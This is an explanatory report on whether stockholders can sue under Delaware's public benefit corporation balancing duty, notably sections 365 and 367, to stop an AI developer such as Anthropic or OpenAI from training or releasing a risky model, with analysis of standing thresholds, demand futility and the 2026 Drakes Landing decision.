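# Can a stockholder suit over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty stop risky AI development?

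## What must the directors of a public benefit corporation balance?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with the state, names a benefit to the wider world. Its directors must weigh that benefit along with profit. Delaware, where most large listed American companies are incorporated, created the form in 2013. PBCs are still a tiny part of the stock market, according to a September 2026 CNA explainer; the listed ones include the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear maker Warby Parker. Two of the leading AI developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), are also PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company sells shares to the American public, is dated October 26.

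In that filing Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Its directors must by law consider the people the company's conduct affects, and stockholders who own enough shares can sue if they think the company is being reckless. It is much harder to say whether a judge would then order the company to stop training or releasing a model. That depends largely on ordinary corporate law, to which the PBC rules are a short supplement.

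### How a Delaware corporation is run

Stockholders supply a corporation's capital and elect its directors. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives the board authority over the company's business and affairs, so a stockholder has no right to veto a product launch. Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after other people's property. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves. A stockholder who believes that directors have broken either duty can sue them in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, where a judge decides cases without a jury. Many of these cases are derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes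 to the company.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) gave an unusually full account of what it means for directors to act for the stockholders. James McRitchie, who owned stock in Meta, had sued the company's directors over the harm that Facebook and Instagram allegedly do to society. His complaint drew on leaked internal research, including a finding that heavier Instagram use made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He argued that most of Meta's public stockholders are big funds invested across the whole market, so when Meta profits at the expense of everybody else, those stockholders lose on the rest of their holdings. Directors who serve stockholders should therefore, on his theory, avoid damaging the economy.

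Laster dismissed the case even though he took the factual allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must seek to maximize the long-term value of their own corporation for the benefit of its stockholders, as the people entitled to whatever is left after the company pays everyone else. Directors may consider other interests only as a means to that end. A board may spend money on user safety if it believes the spending will eventually pay off, and Laster thought this gave directors a good deal of discretion, since a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper for long. But if harming outsiders remains profitable over the long term, the ordinary duty gives directors no reason to avoid it.

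Older decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court point the same way. In *Revlon* (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company decided to sell it and favored one bidder partly because he promised to support the price of notes the company had issued. The court found that they had breached their duty of loyalty, because their job in a sale was to get stockholders the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave a more recent example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

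### The three interests

The PBC form changes this. The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the corporation law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 362(a) defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is "intended to produce a public benefit or public benefits" and that "shall be managed in a manner that balances" three interests. Section 365(a) puts the same obligation on the board directly. The directors must balance:

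- "the pecuniary interests of the stockholders", which means their money;
- "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct", a group that can include employees, customers, neighbors and people who have never heard of the company;
- "the specific public benefit or public benefits identified in its certificate of incorporation", the certificate being the charter.

This report uses "balancing duty" for what lawyers usually call the balancing requirement, and "stated public benefit" for the benefit named in the charter. Section 362(b) lets founders choose any "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people or communities, provided that it does not merely benefit stockholders as stockholders. Making a dangerous technology less dangerous would clearly qualify.

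Both sections use the word "shall", but descriptions of the form often soften this duty into a permission. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says the form "allows" the board to pursue profit and mission together. These descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The founders may have chiefly wanted the permission, because it protects a board that gives up revenue for safety from stockholders who would rather have the revenue. But the duty also binds a board that would prefer to put revenue first.

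In July 2026, in its first decision on PBC directors' duties, the Court of Chancery confirmed that those duties have a different purpose from the duties of directors at ordinary corporations. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, reports the judge's holding that PBC directors must balance all three interests even when they sell control of their company, and cannot simply aim for the best price as Revlon's directors had to.

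### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's charter, as amended on May 7, 2026, commits the company "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, posted the 2021 version, which promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a copy with the current wording in Article III.

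OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, has a charter dated October 28, 2025. Its stated benefit is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the charter includes conducting or funding AI research as a way to do so. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Under a special rule in the charter, the board considers only the mission, not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

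Both sentences are broader than a promise to sell affordable glasses. They cover everyone alive, and Anthropic's also covers people not yet born, so at these two companies the stated public benefit largely overlaps with the interests of "those materially affected". Neither sentence favors caution. Anthropic has promised to develop advanced AI, and a director who voted to press ahead could quote the charter in support. A stockholder who wanted to stop a training run would rely on the word "responsibly". An OpenAI stockholder would rely on "ensure", which refers to a result, though a director could reply that the same charter treats research as a way of reaching it.

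Anthropic has told investors that the duty may cost them money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company's filing warns that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at the expense of near-term stockholder value. The Los Angeles Times also quotes the company as saying, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

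### No weights, no ranking, no measure

Section 365(a) does not specify how much each interest should count, which should prevail when they conflict, or how to measure success. Under section 366, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. But the board sets both the objectives and the standards for judging progress towards them. A charter may require an outside standard or certification, though the law itself requires no independent audit, as CNA noted.

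Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, are PBCs with the same stated benefit, to develop AI for the good of humanity. They finish equally capable models in the same week. Tests at each company show that its model could help a moderately skilled attacker break into hospital networks. Three more months of work on safeguards would roughly halve that risk and cost about $2 billion in sales. Each board reads the test reports and questions the staff who ran the tests and those who want to launch. No director stands to gain personally from launching now or waiting.

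Alder's board waits because its directors think that contributing to a serious attack on hospitals would be terrible, and that stockholders can bear a lost quarter. Birch's board launches at once. Its directors note that the same model can help the hospitals' own defenders find security holes, that a competitor with weaker safeguards will otherwise take the customers, and that $2 billion would pay for a lot of safety research. Each board has considered the stockholders, the hospitals and the stated benefit, and each has complied with section 365(a). A judge who privately agreed with Alder would find nothing in the text that makes Birch's decision unlawful.

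If Birch's directors instead look at the sales forecast, ask no questions about the hospitals, and vote to launch, they have not balanced anything. This is about the clearest breach the text allows for. A board with competent lawyers should find it easy to avoid, since the board only has to hold the discussion and keep a record of it.

So the duty has more to do with what directors consider than with what they decide. Still, "balances" seems to mean more than "mentions", so a board that recited the public benefit at every meeting and then always chose the money would arguably be in breach. That reading is much harder to apply to a single launch, because the board will almost always have a reason that sounds like the public good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

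### A duty about the public, owed to somebody else

Directors must consider the hospitals, but the hospitals cannot sue them for failing to do so or for balancing badly. Under the opening words of section 365(b), the PBC rules give a director no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the stated benefit or the company's effect on them. A hospital that lost its records to an attacker using Birch's model might have some other claim against Birch, for example in negligence.

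The PBC form changes what directors must consider, but they answer to the same people as the directors of any other Delaware corporation. In Meta's case, the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on *Gheewalla* (2007), in which the state's Supreme Court held that the directors of a solvent company owe their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, not to its creditors. Enforcement of the balancing duty therefore depends on stockholders, whose own financial interests are one of the three things directors must balance, and section 367 bars suits by those with only a small holding.

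### What a court can order

Laster distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies to decide whether they have broken the law. The standard of review is usually more forgiving. Section 365(a) sets a standard of conduct. The corresponding standard of review is the safe harbor in the rest of section 365(b), which protects most informed decisions by directors with no personal stake. Only a plaintiff who overcomes the safe harbor can reach the question of remedies, and three remedies matter here.

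Damages are money paid to compensate for a loss. In a derivative suit, that loss must be the company's own, which limits the use of damages against AI risk. If Birch's launch hurts hospitals but makes Birch richer, Birch may have no loss to recover, and even a large award would go to Birch, not the hospitals.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A final injunction comes at the end of the case, after the plaintiff has proved a breach and persuaded the judge that money would not be an adequate remedy. The power to issue one against directors is old. The United States Supreme Court held in *Dodge v. Woolsey* (1855) that courts could use "preventive remedies by injunction" to keep directors from violating a charter or misusing the company's capital, where doing so would be a breach of trust. But a good claim does not guarantee an injunction. In the Delaware Court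 of Chancery's *Palkon v. Maffei*, stockholders tried to block a company's move from Delaware to Nevada. The judge let their claim go forward while making clear that the court would not stop the move. (The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2025, so the claim failed too.)

A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are while a case is pending. The plaintiff must show a reasonable probability of winning the case, irreparable harm without the order, and a balance of hardships that favors granting it. Preliminary injunctions are hard to get because the judge must decide on an incomplete record.

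The remedy that matters for dangerous AI is an injunction that halts a model's training or release, or a "stop order". Money paid afterwards cannot undo harm a model has already caused, and once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot get the copies back. A trial can easily take longer than a training run, so a stop order that came only with the final judgment might concern a model that had been on sale for a year. Companies sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model on September 28, 2026 amid security concerns, CNA reported. A stockholder would need a stop order only against a board that had looked at the same kind of evidence and decided to go ahead.

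## Who can sue over a failure to balance?

Only stockholders who together own enough stock can sue. At Anthropic, they currently need about 15,900 shares, worth $2 million. At OpenAI, which has no listed shares, they need 2% of the company, which would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it hopes to get from investors. They must also satisfy Delaware's ordinary rules for stockholder suits, which at Anthropic are harder to meet than the ownership requirement.

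### The text of section 367

Section 367 bars "any action to enforce the balancing requirement" unless the plaintiffs own at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares, "individually or collectively". If the company has shares on a national securities exchange such as Nasdaq, the plaintiffs need only the lesser of that 2% and shares with a market value of at least $2 million. In the Delaware Code's current text, the section also keeps every other condition on derivative suits in force, including section 327 and the court's own rules.

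Outstanding shares are the ones stockholders actually hold, so options and stock units that have not yet turned into shares do not count. The threshold is based on shares, not votes, so an owner of non-voting stock can apparently qualify. The word "collectively" lets small holders combine their shares to meet the threshold. They must meet it on the day of filing, and a later fall in the price does not undo the suit. The legislature did not specify which of a day's prices to use, so a careful plaintiff in a volatile stock would leave some margin.

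Two percent of $100 million is $2 million, so the $2 million figure applies at any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, however large the company grows.

The older version, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), permitted stockholders who met the same test to "maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce section 365(a). It did not mention direct suits, which stockholders bring in their own names over their own injuries. Someone with ten shares could have argued that the threshold applied only to derivative suits, leaving her free to sue directly. The company could have replied that permission for one kind of suit implied that the other was unavailable. No court resolved the point.

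In 2020 the legislature turned the permission into a prohibition that covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action". This barred small holders from suing directly over balancing, including through a class action or a suit seeking only an injunction. The change made it harder for stockholders to stop a training run, because a direct suit avoids several of the obstacles described below. But the new wording also helps plaintiffs a little. By listing individual actions among those it restricts, the legislature seems to have assumed that some balancing suits can be direct.

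The prohibition covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty. The owner of a single share can still sue a director who took a bribe to approve a launch, because that claim rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty. Relabeling a balancing claim would probably not avoid the prohibition, since a judge would look at what the complaint actually attacks. The ownership threshold was no obstacle in *Drakes Landing*, the July 2026 decision on PBC directors' duties, where the plaintiffs held about 30% of a private student-loan company, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

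### What $2 million buys

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, 2026, their first day of trading. The Paypers (2026) put the value of the outstanding stock at about $1.3 trillion. The price fell as low as $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By December 4 it had risen to $126.00, for a market value of about $1.66 trillion, according to the German stock report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The table shows the two branches of the test at each price.

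| Share price | Shares needed to reach $2 million | Approximate value of 2% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | 24,097 | $22 billion |
| $97.17 (close, November 19) | 20,583 | $26 billion |
| $73.85 (low, November 25) | 27,082 | $20 billion |
| $126.00 (close, December 4) | 15,874 | $33 billion |

At the December price, 159 people with 100 shares each could file together, and a sizable pension fund could file by itself. So the threshold keeps out small investors acting alone, but not organized groups. It gets easier to meet as the stock rises and harder after a crash, when $2 million takes more shares, so a company in trouble is slightly better protected.

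The largest holders easily meet both branches of the ownership test. Amazon holds 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, in a class of shares with no general vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Seven companies also bought about $26 billion of that class in a private sale alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. These holders are unlikely to sue, because an order to halt training would reduce demand for what they sell.

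The Paypers expects the listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Those with enough vested stock could meet the threshold alone or with a few colleagues, and some will know far more about a model's risks than any fund manager. But they would be suing their employer, or a former employer whose stock makes up much of their wealth, and many would have promised to keep its information confidential.

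Only the 2% test currently applies to OpenAI. The Paypers reports that the company is seeking a $1.25 trillion valuation, at which a 2% stake would be worth $25 billion. That rules out nearly everyone except its largest backers, such as Microsoft and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. If OpenAI lists its shares, which may happen as early as 2027, the minimum stake would drop to $2 million without any change in the law or the charter.

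### Stock bought after the decision

Section 327 also requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the transaction she complains about, or to have received it later by operation of law, for instance through an inheritance. The rule stops people from buying shares in order to sue over a scandal they have read about. Delaware courts require her to keep her stock while the case goes on, although section 367 itself sets no holding period.

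Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Venture investors and employees who already held stock can bring a derivative suit over a model that the company trained or released before that date, but investors who first bought in the offering cannot, even if the harm appears only in 2027. In *7547 Partners v. Beck* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who had bought in a public offering could not bring a derivative suit challenging terms that the directors had set beforehand.

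A plaintiff might argue that training is a continuing wrong, because every day of it adds to the danger. Delaware courts accept this argument only in narrow circumstances, and usually look for the point at which the directors committed the company to the action. Suppose the board of Birch, the imaginary company that launched its model without the extra safeguards, had approved a four-month training run in October. A person who bought stock in November would probably be too late to challenge the run. She could still challenge a February decision to release the model, if the board actually made a new decision then.

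The bar matters much less for future models. *Anthropic Aktie* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November that the company would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons. If the board later approved that run, everyone who had bought stock in the offering and kept it would have owned it at the required time.

Pooling complicates the timing rule when a group reaches $2 million only by including people who bought after the challenged decision. The group meets section 367's ownership requirement, which applies on the day of filing, but the late buyers are not proper derivative plaintiffs under section 327. No court has decided whether such a group may sue. The second sentence of section 367 suggests not, because it preserves the other conditions for "the plaintiffs", so a lawyer would be wise to reach $2 million with only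 stockholders who bought before the decision.

### Whose claim is it?

Section 327 applies to derivative suits and not to direct ones, and so does the requirement to go to the board first. A great deal therefore depends on which kind of suit a balancing claim is. The test comes from *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), in which the Delaware Supreme Court reduced the matter to two questions:

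- Who suffered the alleged harm, the corporation or the stockholders individually?
- Who would receive the benefit of the recovery or other remedy?

If the answer to both questions is the corporation, the suit is derivative. A complaint that Birch's reckless launch exposed the company to lawsuits and ruined its reputation is plainly derivative.

A complaint that asks only for an order to halt training is harder to classify as direct or derivative, because the company would have to obey the order and the people who benefited most might be outside the company. One argument for treating the suit as direct relies on *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). A stockholder of DSC Communications claimed that the board had signed away its statutory authority in an employment contract with the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court treated this claim as direct, partly because the plaintiff asked for a declaration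 that the contract was invalid, not for money. He lost because the contract did not give away the board's authority. A stockholder who says that Birch's directors never balanced at all similarly claims that the board has not done the job the statute gives it, and she wants it to start.

On the other side, *Grimes* is older than *Tooley*, and all stockholders share the right to have the company run lawfully through the company itself. In *El Paso v. Brinckerhoff* (2016), a partnership case, the same court held that a plaintiff cannot make a claim direct merely by pointing to a breach of the governing agreement if the business suffered the loss. A company would argue that a failure to balance is just mismanagement, which makes the claim derivative. That seems more likely to be right for most balancing claims, though a suit for an injunction against a board that held no discussion at all would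 have a fair chance of counting as direct.

According to a review of the Delaware cases by the law firm Willkie (2022), plaintiffs can no longer bring certain stockholder claims as both derivative and direct. In *Brookfield v. Rosson* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court abandoned an exception that had allowed this for some claims that a controlling stockholder had diluted the other stockholders.

### Asking the board first

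A corporation owns its legal claims, and its board decides whether to pursue them. A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must therefore either demand that the board act or allege specific facts showing that a demand would be futile.

Making the demand usually works against the plaintiff. By asking, she concedes that the board is fit to decide, and if it refuses, a court will generally respect the refusal under the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors acted properly. The board can also take time to investigate while the training run continues. Most plaintiffs therefore argue that a demand would be futile.

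*United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021) sets the current test for when a stockholder can bring a derivative suit without first demanding that the board sue. Facebook's board had approved a change to its stock that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his shares without losing control. Stockholders sued, and the company dropped the plan after spending more than $20 million on its defense. It also paid $68.7 million towards the plaintiffs' legal fees. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because the fund had not made a demand or shown that one would be futile.

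A court now examines the directors one at a time. Demand is futile if at least half of them have one of these problems:

- The director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct.
- The director faces a substantial likelihood of liability on one of the claims.
- The director is not independent of somebody who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

The second item is almost useless in a balancing suit. The court held in *United Food* that a director does not face a substantial likelihood of liability on a claim for which the charter excuses her from damages. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from damages for carelessness. Under Section 365(c), such a clause also covers a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest, because that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose unless the charter says otherwise.

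Futility is hardest to show in the kind of suit that best fits the goal of preventing harm, one that seeks only an injunction. The plaintiff isn't asking the directors for money, so she can hardly argue that fear of having to pay would distort their judgment about a demand.

She would have to rely on the directors' personal gains and relationships instead. Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills four of them, as Zinner explains. At least half the board means four directors, so even if all three directors not chosen by the trust stood to gain personally from a launch, the plaintiff would still need to discredit one whom the trust had chosen. Owning stock will not normally be enough to discredit a director, because under section 365(c) a director's shareholding creates a conflict over a balancing decision only if it would create one at an ordinary corporation.

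A plaintiff has an easier time if the board did not make the decision she challenges, because directors who never considered a launch have no decision of their own to defend. But the court still asks whether the directors could judge her demand fairly now, and their earlier failure to consider the launch does not by itself show that they could not.

### Getting the records

A stockholder needs the board's papers to plead particular facts about what happened in a boardroom. Section 220 of the corporation law lets her request them before she sues, even if she owns only one share. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery for an order. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* did not use Section 220.

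For years the main dispute under section 220 was how far beyond formal board papers an inspection could go. Courts sometimes allowed emails when the minutes lacked detail. Willkie mentions a case in which the court made a company pay a stockholder's legal fees because the company had opposed a demand too aggressively.

In March 2025 the legislature narrowed the section. A stockholder must now describe her purpose and the records she wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must be specifically related to that purpose. The law also lists what counts as books and records. The useful items for a balancing suit are minutes of board and committee meetings and materials that directors received in connection with their decisions. To get other specific records, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

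This narrowing hurts balancing suits less than many others, because section 365(a) concerns what the directors considered, and minutes and board materials are the natural evidence of that. If Birch's directors saw a sales forecast and nothing about hospitals, the papers on the list would probably show it. The narrowing does more harm if engineers wrote an alarming test report and managers kept it from the board. The stockholder would then receive board papers in which nothing looked wrong, and she would not know the report existed unless somebody leaked it, as somebody leaked Meta's research on teenage girls.

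She must also have a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. This is a low bar, but mere disagreement with the board does not meet it. The Delaware Supreme Court observed in *AmerisourceBergen* (2020) that a court may refuse inspection if the stockholder wants the records only to sue and a purely procedural obstacle, such as lack of standing, would defeat the suit at once. Section 367 looks like such an obstacle for the owner of one share. She could answer that she means to recruit others until the group holds $2 million in stock, or that she wants to raise the matter with the board or at the annual meeting. She should state those purposes in her initial request.

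### Could the Long-Term Benefit Trust sue?

Although the LTBT exists to keep Anthropic faithful to its stated public benefit, it probably could not meet the threshold alone. It holds a single share, and two percent of Anthropic is roughly 260 million shares. The trust's stock, called Class T, has no economic rights and votes only on the directors whom the trust elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

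The remaining test is $2 million in "market value" under section 367, which the Class T share probably does not meet because it has no market. A buyer would get no dividends and no part of the proceeds if somebody acquired the company. One can argue that the power to choose most of the board of a $1.66 trillion company is worth far more than $2 million, but a judge would then have to estimate the value of control instead of using a market price, and the text gives little support for that. No court has considered the question, so this answer is an inference from the section's wording.

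The trust could join a group in which others own $2 million of ordinary stock, since the section allows collective ownership. It could also buy ordinary stock itself if its rules allowed, although that would fit poorly with Anthropic's description of the trustees as "financially disinterested". In either case, the trust's Class T share would add nothing towards the threshold. The trust also needs a lawsuit less than anyone else does, because it can generally remove the directors it elected.

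A director who disagrees with the rest of the board needs stock to sue over the balancing duty, like any other plaintiff. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director without stock bring a derivative suit. A director elected by the trust who thought a launch reckless could still vote against it and tell the trustees.

### People without stock

Like the hospitals, users and the wider public cannot bring balancing suits. Even if directors owed them a duty, section 367 would stop them from suing because they own no shares. The same is true of employees without stock, including those who hold only options or unvested units, which are not yet shares. Anthropic also created a class of stock for employees, Class E, which has a vote on certain limited matters and no economic rights. The market value of a Class E share would be as hard to determine as that of the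 trust's.

Many people will soon have money in Anthropic without being able to sue. MSCI has added the company to its large global indexes, so funds that follow those indexes must buy the stock. A teacher whose retirement savings are in one of these funds owns a piece of the fund, but the fund owns the shares, so only the fund could sue. Its managers would have to decide that a suit to slow down one of their largest holdings was good for their investors.

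Read literally, section 367 excludes public officials too. The Attorney General of Delaware owns no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so the office could not bring an "action to enforce the balancing requirement". The 2% rule does not limit the office's separate powers over corporations, which include asking the Court of Chancery under section 284 to revoke a charter for abuse of corporate powers.

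## How have courts treated the balancing duty so far?

Courts have decided very little about the balancing duty. Delaware seems to have only one written decision that applies it, *Drakes Landing* of July 2026, and the judge dismissed that case without deciding whether the directors had balanced well. The plaintiffs were stockholders of a student lender who thought their board had given up control for too little, and their suit was not over a public benefit. The decision still bears on dangerous AI because the judge worked through each element of the section 365(b) safe harbor and required the plaintiffs to plead facts that would defeat it.

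### A student lender runs short of cash

MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, has issued more than $600 million in loans to international students who come to the United States for college. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook based his account of events mostly on the stockholders' complaint, as judges do on a motion to dismiss.

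MPower's debt terms required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed. Two hedge funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of the company's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. On January 20 the funds offered $15 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they changed the offer to $20 million plus a right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price that later rose to $2.25.

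The last investors, in 2021, had paid $15.50 a share. Converting $109 million of debt at $2.25 a share would create about 48 million new shares, compared with about 7 million at the 2021 price. The funds would end up with nearly 85% of MPower, and everyone else's stake would fall from 74.5% to 15%.

The board accepted the offer provisionally, keeping the right to look for a better one, and Tilden Park's two directors stayed out of the vote. In February the board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors who had no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, which it told to look for investors who would invest the same amount with much less dilution. The committee opened the company's files to interested parties on March 6 and wanted offers by March 15. The plaintiffs complained that Gordian never approached obvious candidates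 such as Sallie Mae and SoFi, and that it turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million.

MPower's outside counsel and its chief executive had recommended a stockholder vote. In March, holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without one. In the final version, the funds lent $28.1 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors. MPower also needed the funds' consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, or hire and fire managers.

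### From an injunction suit to a dismissal

Eleven stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock, including several investment funds and Educational Testing Service, sued to block the deal (Montgomery, 2025, *Student Loan Co. Sued In Chancery Over 'Unfair' Lender Deal*). They claimed that the committee had breached its fiduciary duties and that the defendant funds had helped it do so, and they asked for an injunction.

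| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | The committee approves the financing and MPower signs it |
| August 6, 2025 | The stockholders sue and ask for a fast schedule |
| August 21, 2025 | The court refuses the fast schedule |
| September 17, 2025 | The defendants move to dismiss |
| December 31, 2025 | Last date for the funds' debt to turn into stock |
| April 27, 2026 | At oral argument the plaintiffs drop the injunction claim |
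| July 29, 2026 | Cook dismisses the other two claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again |

The August 21 refusal is the most discouraging part of the case for anyone who hopes to stop a training run. Cook's opinion gives no reason for it, but the plaintiffs had waited more than four months after the signing, and delay usually counts against a party who claims an emergency. On the ordinary schedule, the court took almost a year to rule on whether they had stated a claim, before any evidence or trial. By then, the date for converting the debt was seven months past, and a training run might well have finished.

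Because the plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction, Cook also never had to consider whether a court could stop a PBC from doing something. He ruled on a claim for breach of duty and a claim that depended on it. He did not discuss section 367 or whether the suit was direct or derivative, so the case does not resolve the uncertainties about who may sue.

### No duty to take the best price

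Both sides accepted that the deal was a sale of control. At an ordinary corporation, the *Revlon* rule would therefore have required the directors to seek the best price for stockholders. Cook pointed out that the Delaware Supreme Court has described the rule in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In *Lyondell* (2009), the court spoke of a single duty to get the best price, but in *Malpiede* (2001) it denied that a sale of control creates any new kind of duty. The latter suggests that *Revlon* only requires judges to review directors' conduct more closely.

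Cook concluded that *Revlon*, if it is a duty, cannot bind the directors of a PBC, because section 365(a) makes them weigh other interests against the price. Even the plaintiffs conceded that a court might have to modify *Revlon*. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that advises PBCs, connects this conclusion with what some practitioners call the "sweet pill", the idea that a PBC's board can reject a higher offer from a buyer who will not support the company's mission, where an ordinary board might have to accept. This helps directors who want to put the public first, but not a stockholder who thinks they are neglecting the public.

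Cook was more tentative about the other possibility, that *Revlon* is a standard of review. Under enhanced scrutiny, a judge asks whether the directors' goal was reasonable, whether they took a reasonable path to it, and whether the two fit together. Delaware judges apply it to sales of control because greed or less obvious motives can tempt directors and their advisers to be less than faithful. Cook saw no reason why that temptation should disappear when the company is a PBC. He suggested that a court might apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether this test exists, since the safe harbor resolved the case, but he added in a footnote that the plaintiffs would almost certainly have failed it.

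He cited two law review articles from 2014, the year after the PBC law took effect, that differ on whether *Revlon* applies to these companies. Leo Strine, who became Delaware's chief justice that year, wrote in *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* that the statute makes clear it does not. Strine also thought that the business judgment rule would protect directors who balanced the interests in good faith. Frederick Alexander and colleagues, in *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute*, thought that part of *Revlon* might survive. A judge might test whether the directors had reasonably sought the greatest total value from the sale, counting value to the public as well as to stockholders, and then let them decide how to divide that value under the safe harbor.

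Cook's version would go further than the one Alexander and colleagues imagined, since the judge would examine the balancing itself. A stockholder who feared a reckless model launch would want that kind of review, but she probably could not get it. Cook quotes a 2026 Chancery decision, *YWCA v. Hatteras Funds*, that limits enhanced scrutiny to cases where the circumstances can subtly distort the judgment of even independent directors and the directors are intruding on rights that belong to the stockholders, such as the right to vote. A launch does not take away anyone's vote, so a judge would most likely apply the business judgment rule, even if the stockholder showed that the race with competitors distorts an AI company's judgment as badly as any takeover bid.

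"PBC" enhanced scrutiny might also change little. Directors who meet the safe harbor's conditions have by definition satisfied their fiduciary duties, however closely a judge reviews their decision. Unless a later court reads those conditions strictly, the new test would matter only to directors already outside the safe harbor.

### The safe harbor, element by element

Section 365(b) protects a director's balancing decision if she informed herself, had no personal stake, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The legislature did not specify who has the burden of showing whether these conditions are met, and Cook put it on the plaintiffs. He borrowed the rule from *Ayers v. Foley* (2026), a decision about section 144, which is a separate safe harbor for transactions in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict.

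The plaintiffs therefore have to plead facts in the complaint that support a reasonable inference that the decision was uninformed, conflicted or one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. They have to do this before they can question a director under oath or demand anyone's emails. Defendants normally have to establish their own defenses, and if Cook had treated the safe harbor as a defense, many more complaints would survive long enough for the plaintiffs to see the evidence.

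The plaintiffs conceded that all three committee members were disinterested and independent. They might have challenged Tilden Park's two directors, but those two had stayed out of the January vote and did not sit on the committee. Cook also noted that a director does not have a conflict merely because a party to the deal chose her. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) advise PBC boards to check whether they have enough disinterested directors before a strategic review starts, and to consider having a committee of disinterested directors run the process. An AI company could do the same before a contested launch, which would take only a few meetings.

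**Informed.** The statute contains no definition of this word. Cook turned to the ordinary duty of care, under which directors must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they decide. How badly they have to fail before a court will step in depends on the standard of review:

- Under the business judgment rule, the failure must amount to gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness.
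- Under enhanced scrutiny, the directors' efforts must fall outside the range of reasonableness.
- Under entire fairness, the strictest standard, which judges use mainly when directors or a controlling stockholder have a conflict, it is enough that the process was not fair to the company or its stockholders.

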